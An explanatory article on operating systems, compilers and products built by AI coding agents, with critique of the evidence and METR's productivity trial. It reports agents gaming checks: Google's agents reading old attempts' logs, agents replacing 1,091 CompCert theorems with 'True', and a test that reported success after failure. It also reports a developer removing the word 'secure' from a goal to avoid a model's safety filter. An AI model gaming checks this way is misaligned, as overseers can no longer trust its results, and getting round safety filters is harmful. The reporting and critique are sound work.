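Most of the published reaction to Ginux has come from journalists and their readers, and assessments of the code by named Linux kernel developers are hard to find. Prakash was impressed and wrote that projects that used to need a large team and several years "start to look like weekend side projects". That overstates the evidence, because the large teams were building systems that other people could depend on. The first reader comment on OpenNET only asked whether Kurtzer would later sell Ginux to IBM, which owns Red Hat.

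Kernel developers disagree about AI-written code in Linux itself. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because poor AI-generated patches were wasting too much time. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has told critics of AI that they can make their own version of Linux, according to TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away*. In October, kernel maintainers agreed to stop requiring contributors to disclose AI assistance.

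That month, Torvalds also had Anthropic's Claude Code write experimental changes to the page cache, the part of Linux that keeps recently used file data in memory. TechSpot reports that reviewers soon found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen to overlap in the wrong way. Few people know Linux better than Torvalds, but other experts still had to find the bug. Ginux has 139,000 lines that haven't been through that kind of review. The published speed tests also used only a single core, where races are much less likely to show up.

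Kurtzer writes that compatibility, security, hardware support, standards, community and long-term maintenance "remain the real moat", meaning that they protect an established system from new rivals. Linux users know what to expect across many processors, devices, distributions and companies, but there is no guarantee yet that a program that runs on Ginux today will run on it tomorrow. Kurtzer expects AI-written competitors to appear first in the software layers above the operating system, where a customer can replace one program without replacing everything around it.

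This view suits CIQ, which sells support for a system whose code is free, but the gaps in Ginux mostly confirm it. Some items on Kurtzer's list are easier for agents than others, though. Linux compatibility consists of many behaviours that a program can check, like the web standards on which Ladybird's agents made such quick progress. With a thorough test suite and a few thousand dollars more, an agent might complete many of the 245 partial calls fairly soon.

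Hardware support is slower, because somebody has to obtain the devices, and their manufacturers don't always publish how they work. Trust will probably take longest, because a company that moved its servers to Ginux would want to know who would fix a security flaw in five years' time. At the moment, the only candidate is Kurtzer, working with whichever AI agent he uses by then.

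## Three other operating systems written by agents

Kurtzer judged Ginux by whether it could start software other people had written for Linux. Three earlier projects from 2026 had different goals. Google wanted its agents to build an operating system that could run the game Doom. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, wanted a kernel organised like the one in Windows. Kaan Şenol, a student, set out to make something that could run Snake and Tetris, and ended up with a graphical system that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

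### How Google's agents divided the work

At its developer conference on 19 May 2026, Google showed an operating system that agents had written in Antigravity 2.0, its application for running coding agents. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) reports that the run used 93 sub-agents, 15,314 model requests and more than 2.6 billion tokens, which would cost $916.92 at list prices. The run reportedly took 12 hours, though Google's post gives no duration. All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed at the same job.

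There were seven kinds of agent. The Sentinel turned the user's request into a structured goal, started the Orchestrator and monitored the whole project. The Orchestrator split the goal into milestones and assigned the work. An Explorer read the requirements and earlier logs and wrote a strategy, and a Worker wrote the code, compiled it and ran tests. A Reviewer then checked the design, a Critic tried to break the result, and an Auditor looked for faked results.

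The design also dealt with agents that ran out of context or got stuck. After starting a set number of sub-agents, the Orchestrator saved its notes to files and a fresh Orchestrator took over. A timer checked whether agents were still updating their progress files, and the Sentinel replaced any that had stopped. The Sentinel could announce success only after a final audit.

Lin had dropped the judge and the integrator from FastRender's hierarchy, while Google used three kinds of agent just for checking.

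### The run that finished too quickly

The agents first got the whole system to build suspiciously fast. Google's team found that the agents had been reading conversations from earlier attempts, which nobody had deleted. Google calls this cheating, but doesn't say whether anyone had told the agents not to read them. The team added safeguards and started again, and the system it presented came from the new run.

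The main safeguard Google describes is the Auditor, which searches the code for hard-coded test answers and functions that only appear to work. But code from an old conversation can be genuine, so an agent that inspects only the code would probably miss a repeat of the original incident. People caught the original incident because of its speed. The obvious fix is to delete the old conversations.

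Training data raises a similar problem. Google concedes that undergraduates often write basic operating systems and that many are public. Some teaching systems are fairly ambitious. *Proto* (2025) describes one that students build to run interactive programs on ordinary hardware as well as in emulators. To show that its agents could do more than repeat such code, Google had them reproduce AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Public versions of AlphaZero also exist, so this test doesn't rule out repetition either.

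Within days, AI researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues raised this and other objections in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* They pointed out that Google had reported no comparison between the agents' code and existing systems. Outsiders couldn't make one, because Google had released a short video but not the code, the prompt or the logs.

They also call Google's "single prompt" misleading, since Google mentions "many thousands of lines" of prompts later in the same post. Those lines seem to be the instructions for the seven roles, so the request for an operating system may still have been short. But people wrote them, and outsiders can't tell how many were specific to operating systems. The $916.92 excludes that labour and, apparently, the earlier runs.

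Rabanser and colleagues still think the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused". One reader replied that Google had published too little for anyone to know that. The doubt is reasonable, since Google used a timer to replace stuck agents, probably because some had got stuck. It is safer to conclude that a team of agents can keep working when some of them fail.

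Google offers the same seven-role arrangement to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. An outsider could use it to try to build a similar system, but would have to write a new prompt.

### How little Doom needs

Doom is a popular test because everyone can see whether it works. But it was written for MS-DOS, which did very little for programs by modern standards. In the forum thread *Google I/O*, a commenter named lacewing thinks Doom needed only file access and keyboard input from MS-DOS. MS-DOS didn't manage processes or provide video and sound drivers, so Doom had to do much of that work itself.

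Google's agents were supposed to write process and memory management, a file system, and video and keyboard drivers. A playable game shows that the video and keyboard drivers and some of the memory code work, but much less about whether the kernel can run several programs at once or recover when one crashes.

It is also unclear who wrote the game. Google's post mentions FreeDoom, a free set of levels and artwork for the existing Doom engine, but Engadget's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) describes a Doom clone that the agents coded for their own system. If the agents wrote both the game and the operating system, they could have designed each to suit the other, which is much easier than running a program written for another system.

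Google lists several missing features, including sandboxing, complex multi-threading and floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions and very large numbers). Doom doesn't need floating-point arithmetic, but even a basic modern browser would, because JavaScript uses floating-point numbers for nearly all its calculations.

### A kernel that boots but runs no programs

Suiche asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to write a new version of ntoskrnl, the Windows kernel, in Rust. In June he published an account, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, in the voice of an AI model that calls him "my human". Fable 5 first planned the parts in order of dependency, from basic data types to a boot in QEMU. It then wrote about 5,100 lines of code to manage memory, switch between threads, respond to interrupts and pass requests to devices. After 38 minutes of active work, the kernel had booted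 and passed all fourteen of its self-tests.

The tests were modest. One checked that a thread put to sleep stays asleep for at least the requested time. Another sent data to a device that discards everything it receives. The kernel could not load outside programs and had no user mode, the restricted processor state in which ordinary programs run. Its threads ran only its own tests.

The 38-minute figure drew attention and some disbelief. Maxime Chevalier asked on X whether the model could produce enough tokens for a Windows kernel in that time, and how often anyone could compile and boot it. Suiche answered in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* with figures from the transcript. Fable produced about 407,000 tokens, or 130 to 180 a second, which is fast but possible. A boot takes about eight seconds, and the model needed very few boots because it had first tested the riskiest code as an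 ordinary program outside the emulator.

That answers Chevalier for the kernel that Fable wrote. It doesn't make it a Windows kernel, which Suiche agrees has millions of lines.

Some of Suiche's details are doubtful, though. He says almost all the tokens were code, but 407,000 tokens for 5,100 lines is about 80 per line, several times what a line of code normally takes. Much of the output was probably Fable's hidden reasoning. He also says the model caught two serious bugs before the first boot. According to the original account, one was in code that imitates a processor register for the tests, so the kernel itself may never have had it.

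Suiche doesn't claim that the kernel is correct. He notes that the model wrote its own tests, and that nobody had yet used tools that systematically search for timing faults between threads.

He has a business interest in people believing that agents can write critical software. The first post ends with a job advertisement for Tolmo, which develops agents for security work. But he has published the code and put a working copy on the web, so sceptics can check far more of his claims than of Google's.

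### Eight days to run a few Microsoft programs

Suiche used Claude Opus 4.8 for nearly all the work after the first boot. Fable's safety filters can block work related to cybersecurity, and much of the remaining work was close to that subject. He had deleted the word "secure" from the project's goal when he switched to Fable.

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* gives these figures for the two models, where a turn is one response from the model:

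| | Fable 5: the first boot | Opus 4.8: drivers and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 minutes of active work | about 8 days |
| Turns | 197 | 7,491 |
| New files written | 45 | 91 |
| Lines in those files | about 5,200 | about 7,400 |
| Edits to existing files | 18 | about 1,290 |

Fable wrote about two-fifths of the lines in new files but took less than 3 percent of the turns and made less than 2 percent of the edits. The line count greatly overstates the first boot's share of the work, because the later work was mostly finding out why something failed and changing the code. Turns aren't an ideal measure either, since Fable's were longer. But even if Opus worked only eight hours a day, the first boot took about 1 percent of the total time.

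The first version lacked several things needed to run a Windows program. The kernel has to load the parts of the program's file into memory and adjust the addresses inside them. It must then run the program in user mode, so that a fault in the program can't damage the kernel. The program also needs *handles*, numbers that identify resources such as open files and the text console.

Windows programs normally call functions in Microsoft's libraries, such as kernel32, which in turn call the kernel, so Suiche's project needs versions of those libraries as well. It uses its own and connects each program to them by matching function names. Kurtzer could use Rocky Linux's own libraries unchanged because a Linux kernel's system calls are stable enough.

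At the end of the eight days, three small Microsoft tools ran to completion: `sort.exe`, `choice.exe` and `where.exe`. The Windows command line, `cmd.exe`, could start and exit but couldn't yet carry out arbitrary commands. The kernel could also load unmodified Windows drivers. Suiche names one on his demonstration page, *nanokrnl*. It is `null.sys`, which is about as simple as a driver can be because it has no physical device to control.

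The command line worked by early July. *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab* (Suiche, 2026) describes how the project reached that point. When a program needs a function that doesn't exist yet, the kernel connects the program to a placeholder that returns zero and logs the function's name. Someone then implements the function, and the program runs a little further. But some Windows functions return zero to report success, so a program may continue as though the missing work had been done.

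Even then, `dir | sort`, which should pass a list of the files in a folder to the sorting tool, didn't work. One reason was that Suiche's kernel was designed with one table of handles for all programs, whereas Windows keeps a separate table for each, so a handle meant for one program could refer to another program's console. The original self-tests couldn't have exposed this flaw because they didn't involve any programs.

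By July, Suiche had renamed the kernel nanokrnl, and it ran in a browser tab inside an emulator made for the purpose. In *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I*, a post on Suiche's blog, Twinkle explains that the emulator implements "exactly enough" of a processor for this kernel and its programs, and skips most of the usual start-up. Anyone can easily try the kernel this way, but running in this emulator is no harder a test than running in QEMU. In *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part III*, Twinkle confirms that the kernel had never run on real hardware.

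### A student's system

VibeOS, which Şenol released in January, is the only one of the three systems known to have run on a physical computer. Şenol studies computer engineering at the Polytechnic University of Turin, according to Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* (2026). In *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*, he writes that he doesn't know systems development and wrote none of the code.

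Şenol used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 over 64 documented sessions. The work took about a month, and he thinks it would have taken two weeks without his breaks. He divided it into small steps and watched for mistakes Claude kept repeating. When a bug involved more files than Claude could read at once, he gave the files to Google's Gemini and passed its explanation back to Claude.

Şenol also found that Claude fell into a "demo" mode, writing code like a beginner's tutorial, unless it began a session by reading the notes and code from earlier ones. He describes this reading as motivating the model, but it may simply have shown Claude how the existing system worked. He didn't try to separate the two explanations.

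VibeOS has a desktop with movable windows, a file manager, a text editor, a music player, a simple browser and more than 60 programs in all. Şenol, who published *VibeOS* as kaansenol5, lists the code that came from other people in its README. This includes the Doom engine, the C compiler, the Python interpreter and the libraries for encryption, fonts, images and MP3 files. Claude didn't write these components, but it had to adapt them all to the new system.

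The system has no memory protection and no system calls. Programs call the kernel's functions directly, and any program can overwrite another program's memory or the kernel's. Tech Newsday reports that modern websites routinely crash the whole system.

Şenol acknowledges these gaps and warns that he hasn't tested everything. Feature lists for such systems can be much less reliable. Tom's Hardware describes an outside test of Vib-OS, an unrelated project with a similar name. Its author had promised networking, a graphical interface and support for several kinds of real hardware, but the tester found serious bugs and couldn't get Doom to run.

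### What a Raspberry Pi tests that an emulator doesn't

Şenol spent the first ten sessions on the bootloader, kernel, command line, file system and the beginnings of the desktop. Sessions 33 to 55 were mostly about getting the system to work properly on the Pi, but also covered encrypted web connections.

The processor's cache causes much of the difficulty of such work. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and changes to it may reach main memory only later. Devices often read main memory directly. If the kernel alerts the USB controller to a new request while the request is still in the cache, the controller reads whatever was in main memory before, and the keyboard doesn't respond. To prevent this, the kernel has to write the cached data to main memory before it alerts the controller.

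QEMU doesn't reproduce this delay, so a kernel that omits the step can work in the emulator and fail on the Pi, possibly only some of the time. A developer can leave the cache off, but then everything runs very slowly. Şenol says the USB driver, the system's speed and turning on the data cache took a long time.

Real devices are also less predictable than emulated ones. On a USB hub, VibeOS may not find the keyboard unless the keyboard is plugged in before the mouse. Şenol suspects this happens because some mice also identify themselves as keyboards. The system doesn't detect devices connected after it starts, and he advises users with USB trouble to restart up to five times. The graphics processor, sound over HDMI and Wi-Fi were too difficult to support, and without Wi-Fi, VibeOS has no network connection on the Pi.

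Agents also get feedback much more slowly from physical hardware than from an emulator. With a Pi, a person usually has to copy the system to a memory card, restart the computer and describe what appears on the screen. Finding an intermittent fault may take many rounds of this.

### What the makers knew and how they directed the agents

Suiche has worked on low-level software for decades and probably knows the most about kernels. He gave Fable a one-line goal and left it to write the first version, but he doesn't say how often he stepped in over the next eight days. Google's team wrote the agents' instructions in advance and says that nobody guided or corrected the agents during the final run. The team doesn't say how much its members knew about operating systems. Şenol knew little about kernels and directed the agent step by step.

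Şenol's system nevertheless has the most visible features. Close direction seems able to make up for a lot of missing expertise when the goal is a demonstration. But Şenol could judge the system only by what he saw it do, and a missing barrier between programs is invisible until something crashes. Adding the barrier now would also be hard, because every program would have to use system calls instead of calling the kernel directly.

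Fable's first version of Suiche's kernel had no such barrier either, but the model arranged one of the processor's tables as Windows does so that system calls would be easy to add later. By asking for the Windows design, Suiche benefited from decisions that Microsoft's engineers had made long before. He also tested the kernel with programs that Fable couldn't adjust to fit it, which exposed the fault in the handle table. Almost everything that runs on VibeOS, by contrast, was written or adapted for it.

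All three systems are demonstrations. VibeOS is the closest to usable software because someone could write a small program on it, but Şenol doesn't report using it for ordinary work and has stopped developing it. nanokrnl might have a narrower use in studying Windows drivers. Suiche suggests running drivers on it because the system's owner can trace or refuse every request they make, but he doesn't report that anyone has done so. Google's system is the hardest to judge because outsiders can't run it, and a video of Doom doesn't show that it is more than a demonstration.

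## A C compiler and a million-line product from the AI companies

Google showed a video of its operating system but did not release the code. In February 2026, Anthropic released the source and full change history of a C compiler that its agents wrote, so outsiders could find out what the compiler did badly. Six days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI described a software product of about a million lines whose engineers had typed none of the code. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they were writing about, which is a good reason to give most weight to what other people have checked.

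### How sixteen agents shared the work

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel and replace GCC, the compiler normally used for it. He specified a few parts of the design and left the rest to 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6. According to his account for Anthropic, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as the Postgres database and the game Doom.

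Each agent had its own copy of the code. A short script ran the agent in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same instructions whenever one ended. To claim a task, an agent created a small file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control system rejected its file, and the agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file.

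Locks had failed at Cursor, where Lin's first agents all had to lock one shared file. Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, so an agent that forgot to release its claim would have held up only that task. He also didn't need a planner, probably because the failing tests already listed the work to be done. A few agents had special roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design from a Rust programmer's point of view.

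The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, about 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, commands and code that the agents later replaced.

### Why the tests had to be nearly perfect

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Nobody was supervising the agents, so if a test accepted a wrong result, they would continue working from it. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and watched for the agents' mistakes so he could add tests for them.

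Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) calculates the chance that all 351 of the compiler's source files would be correct. If each file had a 99 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance would be 0.99^351, or 2.9 percent. At 90 percent per file, it would be practically zero. These are roughly the odds the agents would have faced without tests. Agents can improve the odds by repeatedly testing and correcting their work, but only where a test can detect the fault.

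The tests also had to suit a language model. Thousands of lines of test output would have filled its context, so the harness printed a few lines and saved the rest in a log that the agent could search. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it see whether its latest change had broken anything. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

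Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change, but he still couldn't get the agents to fix some of the compiler's limitations. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### GCC as a trusted reference

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of them, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

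Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC as a *trusted reference*, a compiler whose output he could assume was correct. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could move some of those files to GCC and try again. If one file out of 256 is faulty, halving the group each time finds it in eight builds. Different random selections led agents to different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

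A trusted reference saves developers from having to work out the right answers in advance. Ladybird's developers relied on this when they compared their old C++ code with its Rust replacement. But the reference can be wrong. Michael Malis is rewriting the Postgres database in Rust, and Luu, in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, reports that his tests have uncovered several bugs in Postgres. A rewrite that matched Postgres in every case would have copied those bugs.

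The comparison also covers only the properties someone chose to check. Carlini's harness checked whether the kernel worked, and we can infer little from that about how fast the compiled code runs.

### How slow the compiled programs are

Carlini writes that the compiler produces less efficient code with all optimizations on than GCC does with them all off. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes a test with SQLite, the small database that Cursor's later agents rewrote. SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct results for 42 operations but took 2 hours and 6 minutes. It took 10.3 seconds when built with unoptimized GCC, which made the new compiler's version 737 times slower.

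That number is misleading, because a single query took up almost all of the two hours. The other 41 operations took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. The post attributes the slow query to the compiler moving values in and out of memory when they could stay in the processor's much faster registers. But in a small test of this behavior, the new compiler's code was only about four times slower than unoptimized GCC's, while the query was 158,000 times slower. The post also says the query needs about a billion steps, which no processor could finish in the 0.047 seconds that the GCC version took. The GCC version must have reached the answer in fewer steps. Perhaps the new compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that finds the faster method. The database would still return the right answer by the slower method, so a test that checked only the answer would miss the error.

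Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satire, but its measurements are detailed. It covers eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of benchmarks, on three modern processors. On average, performance with Claude's compiler was more than 70 percent lower than with GCC, and one program crashed every time on the Arm processor.

### How often it gets programs wrong

Within hours of the release, users found that on newly installed Fedora and Ubuntu systems, the compiler couldn't compile the "Hello world" example from its own instructions. It failed because it didn't look in the right folders for two standard files.

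The Linux claim also needs qualification. In the test that harshanu.space describes, the compiler compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the linker, which joins compiled files into one program, reported more than 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, who had warned that the project's own linker and assembler (the tool that turns a compiler's output into machine code) were still buggy and used GCC's versions in his demonstration. The outside test probably relied on the project's own assembler for the C files. Carlini had also disclosed that on x86, GCC compiles the code for the first stage of starting Linux, because the new compiler's output for that stage was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.

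The best test of correctness came from John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs. Someone had already tested the compiler with two of them, and it had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each program that failed down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 programs from each tool and found no more errors. This gives 95 percent confidence that the compiler mistranslates fewer than one in 65,000 such programs.

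The 11 bugs were fairly basic. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, which has no negative numbers, -8 should become 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as -8. Regehr thought the bugs looked like the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully. Compilers written by people have bugs too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported that every compiler tested with Csmith sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. But Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug this simple in GCC. Outsiders have examined the AI-written compiler unusually well, but it is still a demonstration. Regehr thinks it "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers, though he also thinks many programmers couldn't make such a capable compiler in six months.

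### Whether a compiler is too easy a test

The C language has a written standard, large test suites and several mature compilers with public source code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler project, says compilers are unusually easy for a model to learn from because they have a conventional layered structure and it is always clear whether the result works. He describes Claude's compiler as a competent textbook design with "nothing novel" in it, and says Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

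Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but as with Rašić's browser, that doesn't rule out copying from the training data. Lattner, who learned from GCC when he built his own C compiler, doesn't object to AI learning from existing code. But he mentions that others have found parts of the compiler that strongly resemble existing code, including standard header files.

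*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes scientific software that a physicist and AI agents developed with methods adapted from Carlini's. It argues that agents could write the compiler unsupervised because a compiler only has to match GCC's results, whereas a physics program can match the expected numbers for physically wrong reasons. This is a fair point about correctness, but it leaves out speed. A compiler would be of little use if its programs always gave the right answer but ran at a third of the normal speed.

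Lattner's more serious worry was that the agents had built parts of the compiler to pass its tests, so it wouldn't handle other programs well. Regehr's experiment two weeks later is some evidence against this. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too specialised to repair, but 11 small fixes were enough for the part of C that his tools cover.

### What newer models have done

Carlini had been giving the same task to each new Claude model. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

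By November 2026, a single agent could also write an assembler and a linker, the two tools that Carlini's agents had left unfinished. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write both, along with a C compiler and a small operating system for the tools to build. The agent wrote the three tools in 6.2 hours and about 6,400 lines of code. They handle only a reduced version of C, with no numbers wider than 32 bits, so they couldn't build Linux.

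An existing C compiler translated the new tools once. The resulting version translated the same source code into a second version, which then translated it into a third. The second and third versions were byte-for-byte identical, so the agent's own compiler had generated every instruction in them. A compiler can pass this check and still repeat the same mistake, so the agent also started the whole operating system and compared its output with the expected output. This showed that the compiler confused the backspace character with the letter b, so typing a b in a command worked as a backspace. Of the 113 faults that Monperrus counted in the system, 45 gave no error message. The agent's tests had 12 more, and the worst of those made a test report success after a failure.

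A project led by an expert went much further on correctness. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it produces does what the C program should do. Its first version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one of them, directing parallel agents, moved CompCert's core, which has 149,000 lines in the original, from the proof language Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, only three gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work.

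The agents had the original to follow, so this was more like Ladybird's move to Rust than writing a compiler from scratch. Even so, the first audit found that they had replaced 1,091 of the theorems with "True", which is trivial to prove, so the proof checker would have accepted every one. Other agents caught the problem because the expert's workflow had them compare each theorem with the original before anyone spent much effort on the proofs.

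GPT-6 Astra also had 24 hours to optimize the new version. Programs compiled with the result took 11.7 percent less time on a set of small tests than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the proof still held. This was only one run, but it is a big change from Carlini's compiler, whose optimized code he couldn't get to run as fast as unoptimized code from GCC.

Two benchmarks test whether agents can rebuild existing software. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program and its documentation, and the agent must write new code that behaves the same way. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) also requires agents to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. In *ProgramBench*, models tended to put everything in one large file, quite unlike human programmers. Such a program could behave correctly and still be very hard to extend, which would be a serious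 weakness in a product that people expect to keep changing.

### A product without a reference program

OpenAI's engineers were making something new, so they had no finished program to compare it with. Ryan Lopopolo (2026), who worked on it, doesn't say in *Harness engineering* what the product does, but he writes that the project began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tooling and documentation, all written by Codex. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and a few outsiders were testing an early version.

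Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day according to Lopopolo. That average seems to be based on a seven-day week and only the original three engineers. At about 670 lines per pull request, each engineer would have had to review more than 2,300 new lines a day, far too many for anyone to read carefully.

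### What took the place of human review

People on the team may review a pull request, but they don't have to. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve it. It then often merges the change itself.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear instructions. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex add that to the repository. They began with one big instruction file, but it left too little room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for design documents, plans and a list of known weaknesses. Agents can see only what is in the repository, so any decision the engineers make in a chat has to be recorded there. Automatic checks make sure the documents are up to date, and one agent regularly looks for any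 that no longer match the code.

The team turned its views on design into rules that a program can enforce. Each part of the product has the same layers, from basic data types up to the screens that users see, and a layer may depend only on those below it. The code that runs a service, for example, can't depend on the code that draws a button. If an agent breaks the rule, a linter (a program that scans code for forbidden patterns) rejects the change and shows an error message with instructions for fixing it. Other rules limit the size of files and standardise names.

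Agents can also run the product. Each change gets its own running copy of the product, which Codex can click through like a user while it reads the logs. An engineer can then set a requirement, such as starting up in under 800 milliseconds, and have the agent measure whether the product meets it.

Despite these checks, the code gradually got worse, because Codex copies existing patterns, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down more of their standards as rules and had agents look for violations in the background. Most of the resulting fixes take a person less than a minute to review.

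The team lets most changes through quickly, and when a test fails only some of the time, agents often just run it again. Lopopolo argues that this makes sense when agents can correct mistakes easily and people's time is scarce. That may well be true for an internal tool, but in a browser or a kernel, an attacker could exploit a mistake before anyone corrected it. Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs or failures, so it's hard to tell how much the lack of human review harmed the product.

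### The one-tenth estimate

Lopopolo writes that the team estimates the product took about a tenth of the time they would have needed to write the code by hand. Lopopolo doesn't explain how they arrived at that estimate, and nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

Three engineers working for five months make 15 person-months, so the estimate implies about 150 person-months by hand, or somewhat more if it counts the engineers who joined later. To write a million lines in that time, each engineer would have to finish more than 300 lines every working day, far more than most people manage. The COCOMO formula would put a million lines at about 280 person-years and the speedup at over 200x, which is presumably not what the team meant.

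More likely, it had a smaller program in mind. Some of the million lines, such as the linters and much of the documentation, exist only because agents wrote the rest. Codex also rewrote parts of some public libraries because the originals were hard for it to work with. A team working by hand would have skipped much of this. The estimate depends on how much, which Lopopolo doesn't say.

Writing all the code by hand is also an odd comparison, because few teams would now work that way. A more useful comparison would be with engineers who use agents freely but edit the code themselves whenever that is quicker. OpenAI's team banned writing code by hand to force itself to improve its tools, and the ban may have slowed the work.

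The estimate also depends on what counts as finished. Replit, another company that sells a coding agent, had models build 17 web products through a series of feature requests and then tested each product as a user would. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that the three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans, but at most 65 percent of their products passed every one. Each product had an average of 32 plans, so even a 2 percent failure rate can leave many products with at least one fault. A team could save a lot of time on the first version and then lose some of it finding the last few faults. The results are improving quickly, though. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3 to 53 percent on the public part of the benchmark.

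A proper test would give several similarly skilled teams the same written requirements and randomly choose which could use agents. Outsiders who didn't know how each product was made would decide when it was finished. The test would count all the engineers' hours, including those spent on rules, tools and Friday clean-ups. The teams would then maintain their products for at least a year, because, according to Lopopolo, it isn't yet known how well the structure of agent-written software holds up over time.

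This would be expensive, even for OpenAI. A cheaper version would randomly assign individual features of one product to engineers with or without agents, but those without agents would be at a disadvantage in code arranged for Codex. OpenAI has since published data on how its agents do on research tasks, but those data don't measure how long this product would have taken by hand. The company could at least ask engineers to estimate how long new features will take before anyone starts on them, then have people build a random few by hand to check the estimates.

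## METR's experiments on how much AI speeds up developers

OpenAI's team based its estimate that agents had cut the time for its product to a tenth only on its own judgement. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has run controlled experiments, though on much smaller tasks. The first, from early 2025, became widely known because the developers were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so that result is now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between what developers felt and what METR measured still matters for judging today's estimates.

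### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* and paid them $150 an hour. Each regularly contributed to a large open-source project, with an average of five years and 1,500 commits on it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old, so they were much more like Ladybird than like the empty project in which Kurtzer started Ginux.

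Each developer supplied a list of real work for the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to avoid all generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

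Because of the coin toss, the two groups of tasks should differ only by luck and in the use of AI. It also helps that the developers defined each task before the toss, since counts of pull requests or lines of code can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces or the AI writes longer code. Earlier trials by other researchers had mostly found gains from AI, but they used such counts or short exercises written for the experiment.

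The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and found +19 percent. As a speedup, that is 1/1.19, or about 0.84x. The plain averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks that got AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the statistical model corrects for this.

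The estimate is rough because the study had so few developers. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI (METR, 2026). A large average gain for these developers is therefore very unlikely, but the interval only just excludes no effect.

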